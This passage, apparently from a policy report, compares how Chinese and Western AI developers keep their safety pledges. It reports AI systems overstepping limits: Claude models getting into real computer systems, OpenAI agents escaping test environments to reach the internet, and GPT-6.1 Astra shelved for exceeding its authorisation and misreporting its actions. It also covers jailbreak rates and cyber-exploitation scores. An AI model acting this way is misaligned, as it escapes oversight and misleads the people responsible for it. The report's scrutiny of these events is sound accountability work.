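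CAICT cites OpenAI as its example of a company that sets limits for frontier risk. Its examples of testing for deceptive behaviour come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Western research groups. A Chinese institute promoting a Chinese pledge would presumably have preferred domestic examples, so CAICT probably had no good ones that companies had published.

CAICT also acknowledged that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to a single business unit, and that a small department struggles to influence a big corporate group. A company can therefore appoint a safety team, as the pledge's first point requires, without giving it any power to make a product division wait. CAICT found that companies varied widely in their ability to test their own models, and that the industry had no established way to share information about flaws and attacks.

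Half a year after the disclosures, CAICT still described confirming their accuracy as future work. It has since invited companies to submit models for testing and plans to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

### What DeepSeek made public

DeepSeek's public account of its safety work is mostly general. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes a document in which DeepSeek explains how its models work and how it trains them. DeepSeek writes that it evaluates safety, attacks its own models and develops internal systems for managing risk. It says it uses specialised data to bring the models closer to human values, and automatic filters and human review to correct some problems in its data. It also admits that its models may produce false information and that it can't guarantee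 they won't.

These statements fit the pledge's point on transparency. But they don't specify which attacks DeepSeek tried on a particular model or how often those attacks worked, so they would be almost impossible to disprove.

DeepSeek has published at least one precise and unflattering result. Its technical papers report a jailbreak rate for its models up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* in Lingua Sinica, a China Media Project newsletter. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek claimed to have solved the problem with a "risk control system", but Lingua Sinica doubted this after trying some jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website.

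DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing this comparison, which a company interested only in its image would have left out. The proposed solution is less reassuring, because if the risk control system runs on DeepSeek's own servers, it doesn't apply when people download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

DeepSeek may also have done more about frontier risk than it has made public. James Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities but kept the results private. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek went beyond the pledge, which doesn't mention either capability. Foreign governments still couldn't rely on these tests without seeing the results.

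### Whether companies signed the 2025 version

Accounts conflict over who signed the Commitments Framework (2025). AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments" in July 2025. James Zhang and colleagues write that five companies that had not signed in December 2024 signed the updated version. A third possibility is that no company could sign in July, because the text was a plan for the next stage of work.

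The evidence best supports the third account. CnAISDA's members launched the framework, and the announcement lists no companies as signatories. CAICT promised to work with "the signatory companies" afterwards, which makes sense if it meant the companies that signed the 2024 pledge. If there was no new list to sign, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that it had backed out.

Most likely, the five new companies joined the existing pledge after its launch, and James Zhang and colleagues treated the enlarged text as the version those companies had joined. The companies may have seen it that way too. CAICT lists 22 signatories, five more than the original 17, and counts all of them under the 2024 pledge. At least one of the five had apparently joined by July 2025, because 18 companies made disclosures that month.

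The promise to prevent misuse "in frontier fields" appears only in the 2025 text. If companies have signed only the 2024 version, it is unclear whether any Chinese developer has accepted that promise. CAICT could settle the question by publishing a dated list of which text each company signed.

### The missing Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments were more specific, requiring signatories to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Zhipu had about nine months to do this. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only around the deadline, so they could reasonably have taken longer.

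James Zhang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, as AI Frontiers had also found in 2025. The Chinese companies were not the only ones to miss the deadline. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish.

One piece of evidence that Z.ai did better is the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 summary of compliance with the Seoul commitments. The institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, appears to list Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. But its AI Safety Index, released soon afterwards, found no public framework at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

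The conflict may come from what Z.ai (Zhipu) told the institute about itself. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that the company had answered the institute's safety survey by July 2025, when DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had not. Asia Financial reports that Z.ai also indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. The institute may have counted an internal or unfinished document as a framework, but an internal document doesn't fulfill the promise companies made in Seoul to publish their frameworks.

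There is less evidence for 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing and updating fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe. The group includes no Chinese company. This is only indirect evidence about Z.ai, and it is weaker still for MiniMax and 01.AI. But none of the three appears to have published a framework by late 2026.

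Chinese companies did better where Chinese law required them to act. The late-2025 index praised practices that Beijing's rules require, including content labels and incident reporting, and said these practices gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western firms on some measures.

### A Chinese model for a safety framework

Chinese developers that wanted to write a framework could start from a Chinese document instead of an American one. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which they hoped other developers would adopt. It covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

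The framework has two kinds of limits. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable risk. As James Zhang and colleagues describe it, a developer would work through these steps:

1. Before training a model, it estimates what the model will be able to do, using known relationships between computing power, data and performance.
2. Before release, it tests the model for dangerous capabilities.
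3. If the model comes close to a yellow line, it strengthens its protections and arranges more oversight before going on.
4. If the model crosses a red line, it may have to restrict further development or keep the model from the public.
5. After release, it continues to monitor the model.

One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To test for this, the framework recommends question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which measures knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. A high score would give the developer a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't prove that the model could help make a weapon.

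The Shanghai AI Laboratory also helped CAICT release the Commitments Framework (2025) that same month, so its drafters very likely knew how to write red lines but left them out.

The laboratory and Concordia AI used the framework to assess Chinese and foreign models, with testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This is an advance for Chinese safety testing. But a research laboratory would lose less from red lines than a company with paying customers waiting for its next model.

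No commercial developer appears to have publicly adopted the framework, though some may use parts of it privately. James Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that Chinese labs acknowledge dangerous-capability tests but have not systematically adopted them. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

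### How many releases came with safety results

In October 2026 Reuters reported the largest count so far of the safety tests Chinese developers publish. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The models came from Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. At least seven of these nine developers had signed the 2024 pledge.

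| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

A result counted if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a named model, for example on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the company had evaluated the model did not count. The remaining 13 releases presumably disclosed something, but not enough to meet this standard.

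The 3.6% does not measure how well companies kept the pledge. They never promised to publish test results, so a company could have tested every model privately and kept its word. The count also starts almost four years before the pledge.

The counting method also lowers the percentage. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a careful test of only the largest gets credit for one release in eight, or 12.5%, although many readers would consider the family reasonably well covered. The 857 releases also include 116 research models. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and divide their models differently.

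However, the releases from before the pledge can't explain most of the gap. Suppose all 31 results belonged to models released after December 2024, the assumption most favourable to the companies. Even then, half of those models would have a published result only if the nine companies had released no more than 62 in 21 months, or about seven each. That is hard to believe, since they released 857 in under six years. If they released 400 after the pledge, fewer than 8% of those would have a published result.

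According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more worrying than the previous one because it doesn't depend on how small versions are counted. A company could have published tests for one of these risks, as Z.ai did for cyber in 2026, but a foreign government that wanted to assess a leading Chinese model for all three had no complete set of developer results to use.

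SemiAnalysis gave no matching figures for American companies. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models. If someone counted every small American release in the same way, the percentage might also be low. The 3.6% figure alone therefore doesn't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones.

### Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3

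Z.ai gave the clearest public example of a Chinese developer changing a release because of a dangerous capability. On 14 August 2026, it launched GLM-5.3 through its own coding products and paid API. It promised to publish the weights about two weeks later, after further safety evaluation and hardening, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It published them on 28 August.

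Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calls the company's reason unusual. Z.ai explained that the model had become better at finding security flaws than it had planned. It had kept the same base model as in GLM-5.2 and expanded only the later stages of training, so the improvement in hacking came without a new generation of model underneath. Z.ai published these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
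| CyberGym, on finding vulnerabilities | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench, on exploiting them | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed on a two-hour budget | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed on a six-hour budget | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws than two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but worse than both at turning flaws into working attacks. These are specific results for a named model, on one of the frontier risks that worry foreign governments. They also work well as advertising, because the same abilities that would make a criminal want to download GLM-5.3 might lead a security company to buy access to it.

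Z.ai took two other precautions. It used its systems to search 269 open-source projects with Chinese security teams, and reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities. At launch it had made only 53 public, and it notified the affected projects about the rest. The model's licence also requires companies that host it for others to pass a Z.ai safety review if their revenue exceeds a certain level, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026).

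The delay fits the pledge's clause on "appropriate" measures for open-source models. But Z.ai had signed the pledge 20 months earlier, so the jump in the model's abilities explains why it acted in August 2026 better than the pledge does. Anthropic had also set an example that spring by limiting a model with similar skills to trusted defenders. Chinese officials may have asked for the delay in private, but there is no public sign that they did, and the CAC official's warning about models escaping their test environments came only after the weights were released.

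The delay also cost Z.ai very little, so *c* in the earlier formula was small. Customers could already pay to use the model, and for two weeks nobody else could host it. The licence review applies to large hosting companies, which could spread a dangerous model widely but are also Z.ai's competitors. The episode shows that Z.ai will take a cheap precaution against a frontier risk, but not whether it would give up a lot of money to avoid one.

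Z.ai also has not published a threshold for cyber risk, so nobody outside the company can tell whether two weeks of hardening reduced the model's risk to a level Z.ai considered acceptable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the safeguards were still weak.

### Measures credited by the regulator

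The state's influence is easier to see in a campaign the CAC ran in 2026. Its targets included models that companies had failed to file, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. In the first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open-source datasets, according to the CAC's account, which the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree reproduced.

The CAC praised several companies that had signed the 2024 pledge. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its system for matching digital fingerprints. Zhipu built a model that reviews several kinds of content. DeepSeek added software that detects anomalies during data collection and preparation. MiniMax identified and blocked people who tried to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software.

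State pressure explains these measures better than the pledge does, because the companies were responding to a regulator that was removing other companies' products. The two causes overlap, since DeepSeek promised in 2024 to guard against poisoned data and the CAC's campaign gave it another reason to do so. Some of the measures may also have existed before the campaign, and the regulator had an interest in taking credit for them.

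MiniMax's measure is the most relevant to frontier risk because it deals with cyberattacks rather than forbidden content. It suggests that a CAC campaign can push a company to act against dangerous uses of its models. But the CAC did not say how many attempts MiniMax stopped or missed. Blocking phishing software on a public service is also much easier than preventing a capable model from helping with a major attack.

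### Investors and foreign influence

Z.ai now also has shareholders to consider. It became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, at a valuation of $7 billion, according to CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI. It later announced plans to list in Shanghai to raise more money.

A stock market listing could make safety promises more credible, because a company that misleads investors about a serious risk can face legal action. It also adds pressure to release models and increase sales. The delay to GLM-5.3 let Z.ai present itself as careful while it sold access to the model. Investors would probably have reacted differently if Z.ai had kept the model off the market entirely.

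Foreign pressure gives Chinese companies little reason to publish more about safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that people the Society met around the World AI Conference complained mainly about American export controls and the "entity list", which restricts trade with named organisations. Their most common request was for Washington to take organisations off that list as a gesture of goodwill. These restrictions mostly concern chips and military ties, so a Chinese developer could publish an excellent safety framework and still remain on the list.

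Foreign research has had more effect than foreign pressure. Chinese researchers published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI figures in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Many of the papers closely resemble Western work, and researchers at one event said the UK AI Security Institute and several American and British groups had inspired them. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and writes a report on them. People there presumably know what a safety framework contains, so if the company hasn't published one, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason.

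## What Western developers did after signing, and how the records compare

The leading Western developers publish much more about their safety work than Chinese developers do, and in 2026 two of them stopped training or held back a model for safety reasons. But they had already weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe, and most of the restraint came after their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Meanwhile, laws in Europe and several American states are turning some Western promises into legal duties.

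### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of a Western pledge. It scored all 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments from July 2023 onward, using what each had published by the end of 2024.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point only if its public documents showed that it did what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

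The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The companies building the most capable models generally scored higher than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Even so, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list. They were also the only two with arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

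Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores average 17%.) Some build few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Others may have kept quiet because describing their defences could help a thief.

Other scores were too generous. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images although they made no models that produce either. Without those marks, the average falls to about 50%.

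The study measures public disclosure, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could have kept the other seven commitments privately and still scored badly. It could also have scored well while undercutting its promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, since many of them would have tested their models anyway.

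Wang and colleagues blame part of the uncertainty on the White House, which never set up a way to monitor the companies. They suggest that signatories report on each commitment six months after signing. CAICT took a very similar approach, collecting disclosures from 18 companies about seven months after the launch of the AI Safety Commitments (2024). The Chinese pledge was better designed for follow-up, though the leading American companies published more detailed test results without such a request.

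### The promise to pause

Most of the White House commitments were fairly easy to keep. A promise to stop work on a dangerous model is much harder to keep, and Anthropic made one before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, set out the safeguards that models would need at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

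Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 in February and dropped that promise. Its main reason was that the risk of a catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. The new policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still consider a pause, but the decision would depend partly on its competitors.

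Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the risk. If one stops, it bears the whole commercial loss but removes at most a fifth of the risk. If its customers move to a less careful competitor, it removes less than that and might increase the total risk.

This is a reasonable argument, but it applied equally in 2023. A company with no serious competitors could pause easily and would hardly need to promise to do so. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when competitors were pushing ahead, and the new version allows Anthropic to continue in that situation.

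People who followed the policy closely disagree about whether it ever bound the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on the post replied that Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought that retreating openly showed more integrity than quietly breaking the commitment later.

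Anthropic could change the policy without anyone else's consent, so in Schelling's terms it never gave up the freedom to back out. Outsiders could rely on the pause pledge only as long as the company wanted to keep it.

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has argued that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them.

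The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, so rewriting a framework does not automatically break them. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk stays too high has no exception for competitors' actions. A company that released such a model because a rival had already done so would break that promise, unless it first raised its risk threshold.

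### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most important work in the same summer that the index reported a general retreat. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes.

| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks for most of it |
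| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; a successor came out on 17 November |

OpenAI's August pause followed a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It said the new security measures had caused significant costs and delays to research. Closer monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

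Anthropic paused some training after incidents involving its own models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside contractor had misconfigured a test environment. In a separate case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and that most of the paused training had resumed by the start of September.

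OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then set teams of agents to attack its defences. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped their test environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training 11 days after the pause began.

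Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice than any of the short pauses. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers never got the model, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. By contrast, Z.ai's customers could already pay to use GLM-5.3 when the company delayed releasing its weights for two weeks.

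The decision still wasn't a large sacrifice, because OpenAI kept selling the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Businesses also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have held back such a model even if it cared only about its customers. A harder test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that customers loved but that could help someone build a weapon.

### What caused the restraint

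The timing suggests that the training pauses were mainly responses to incidents. Each pause came soon after a model had reached systems it was not supposed to, and both companies gave this as a reason. Anthropic can't have been keeping its promise to pause, because it had dropped that promise months earlier. It is encouraging that a company may show restraint without a pledge. But waiting for an incident is a poor way to handle the worst frontier risks, because the first serious incident could kill many people.

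OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework probably had some effect too. The company also attributed the August pause to early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. After deciding on 7 August that the model might be that capable, OpenAI required its strictest security for all Astra work, and much of that work remained paused until it could move to safer systems. Published thresholds are meant to trigger measures like these, and nothing comparable appears in the public record of any Chinese developer.

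OpenAI still released models that reached the threshold. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Both GPT-6.2 models it released in November also reached the Critical level for cyber, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The framework allows such releases if the safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI decides whether they are.

Fear of the government may also have played a part. In June, days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. These orders did not punish anyone for breaking a pledge, and newer Fable models later went on sale. But American officials have now stopped a leading model over a frontier risk, and no Chinese regulator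 is known to have done the same.

The companies also had reason to expect more rules. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system of government review for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading developers met officials at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about regulation of these models. Stopping voluntarily could make an official order less likely. This motive is hard to separate from the incidents, which alarmed officials and companies at the same time.

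Anthropic's conduct in the spring is better evidence of restraint before an incident became public. From early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. Around the same time, it announced it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic did this less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, and before the Commerce Department ordered anything.

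In the autumn, the two companies mostly returned to normal business rather than showing further restraint. OpenAI had disconnected the models it was training from the internet, but outside reviewers had not verified all of its repairs by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, which means it could speed up the development of new AI. Neither company appears to have announced another training pause by early December.

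### Laws that replace pledges

Western promises about frontier risk are becoming less voluntary. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to all companies that offer such models in the EU, including Chinese ones.

A code of practice describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, test their models, usually with help from outside evaluators, and report the results to the AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but the Act's rules still apply to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.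 It does not appear to have fined anyone under them yet.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

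New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by mandating outside audits, which neither the Chinese pledges nor the Seoul commitments require.

For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion. California's fine alone could not make such a company hold back a profitable model. The duty to report incidents may matter more, because it helps officials learn of breaches.

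Enforcing a company's own framework also gives the company a reason to word it vaguely, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise commitment. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks if they publish the new version and explain why, so a company that wanted to exceed one of its own limits could try to loosen the limit first.

These state laws might not last. The White House has proposed that federal law override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in an AI policy database. The proposal had not become law as of July. If Congress passed it without equally strong federal rules, most of the legal force behind the Western promises would come from Europe.

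### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the American government took a much softer approach. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

1. The company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to get into systems they should not enter.
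2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

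The companies have since agreed on dates. At a meeting on 3 December, they committed to hiring an outside auditor by the end of the year and to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date. These dates make it easy to tell whether the companies have taken these first steps, but a company that hires its auditor on time could still ignore the auditor's findings.

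The Accord makes the contrast between state-guided Chinese promises and voluntary Western ones less clear, because each government now backs a pledge that it has not promised to enforce. The American pledge is more specific about outside checks, and it has the president's signature, while the Chinese one has a research institute's. However, the American pledge contains no risk threshold and no promise to stop, so it is weaker than the Seoul commitments on the most important point.

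A signatory that broke its word could still face action from the FTC, which can treat a false public claim as a deceptive practice. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier settlement over the company's privacy promises. Baker Botts reports that the FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC is not yet known to have punished a leading AI company for breaking a safety promise.

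### Nine companies on one scale

The AI Safety Index is the best available comparison of Chinese and Western developers. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. It used company documents, test results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey.

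Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Robert Trager of Oxford and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The institute gave them a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American publishing habits. It averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

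| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
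| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The six Western companies average 1.54 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the Western lead comes entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, about the same as the Chinese companies. Mistral, a French company, came last and had published no safety framework, although it, like Z.ai, had promised one in Seoul. A foreign government would therefore learn more from knowing which company made a promise than from knowing whether that company is Western or Chinese.

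The reviewers wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation, not independent leadership on safety. They meant this as a criticism, and described leaving long-term safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". But it counts less against the credibility of the companies' commitments, because if a company behaves well to avoid punishment, outsiders can expect it to continue for as long as the regulator cares. However, Chinese regulators have enforced little on frontier risk. All three companies got an F both for assessing dangerous capabilities and for existential safety.

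### Disclosure and conduct in the grades

The index could be unfair to companies that do good safety work in private. The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, and that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety. If DeepSeek did test its models privately for self-replication and cyberattacks, as one report claims, those tests could not have helped its grade.

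Removing the information-sharing area to check for this bias would narrow the overall gap between OpenAI and Z.ai only from 1.40 points to about 1.3. The index could still be biased, because its grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance also depend heavily on what companies publish.

The grades for current harms are a better check. They cover models' performance on outside safety tests, protection of users' privacy, and companies' responses to serious incidents, among other things. OpenAI got a C and Z.ai a C-, only about 0.3 points lower. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did clearly better than Meta, which had faced a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety, and xAI, whose chatbot had helped people make fake nude images. The index therefore seems to favour disclosure, and Chinese companies look much better on measures closer to conduct.

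These grades have their own bias, which probably favours Chinese companies. American courts and newspapers expose much harm, including several deaths allegedly connected with chatbots. Chinese companies face fewer lawsuits and a censored press, so reviewers may hear less about the harm their products cause. The grades for current harms are also a poor guide to frontier risk, because a model that reliably refuses to write insults and protects its users' data can still be very good at helping a hacker.

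On frontier risk, disclosure also matters in its own right. An F for risk assessment may be unfair to a company that tests in secret, but the grade is an accurate measure of how little outsiders can rely on its word.

The evidence behind the grades ends on 3 June, so it excludes Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, along with the pauses that followed. In the next edition, the two highest-ranked companies would therefore have both more serious incidents and more costly restraint on their records than any of their Chinese competitors is known to have.

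## Who can check whether the promises are kept

Most of what the public knows about AI companies' safety work comes from the companies themselves. If a developer promised to test whether its models could help with biological weapons, a sceptical outsider would want to know whether it ran the test, reported the result truthfully, and acted on what it found. Test logs and conversations with staff can show that the test took place. To check the reported score, someone else has to repeat the test or read the model's raw answers. To check whether the company acted on the result, someone has to look at its decisions, including those about models it uses internally and never releases.

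| | Chinese developers | Leading American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the test? | Officials can ask, and do so mainly about content; outsiders can rarely tell | Evaluators with inside access can look, within limits the company sets |
| Did it report the result truthfully? | Anyone can repeat a published test if the weights are open | Customers can test the public version; deeper tests need the company's permission |
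| Did it act on the result? | Outsiders see only what it releases and when | Outsiders see releases, and inside evaluators may see more |

### CAICT as author, organiser and tester

CAICT drafted the Chinese pledge, runs the secretariat of the alliance under which companies signed it, and tests Chinese companies' models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American safety institutes, traces CAICT's work as an outside tester of AI to 2018. Combining these roles has some advantages, because CAICT knows the companies and they answer its requests. But CAICT also presents the pledge abroad as a success, so it has little reason to announce that a signatory broke it. Companies that expect a bad score can stay away from its tests, and the survey suggests that those that take part do so largely for commercial reasons, since a good score impresses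 customers.

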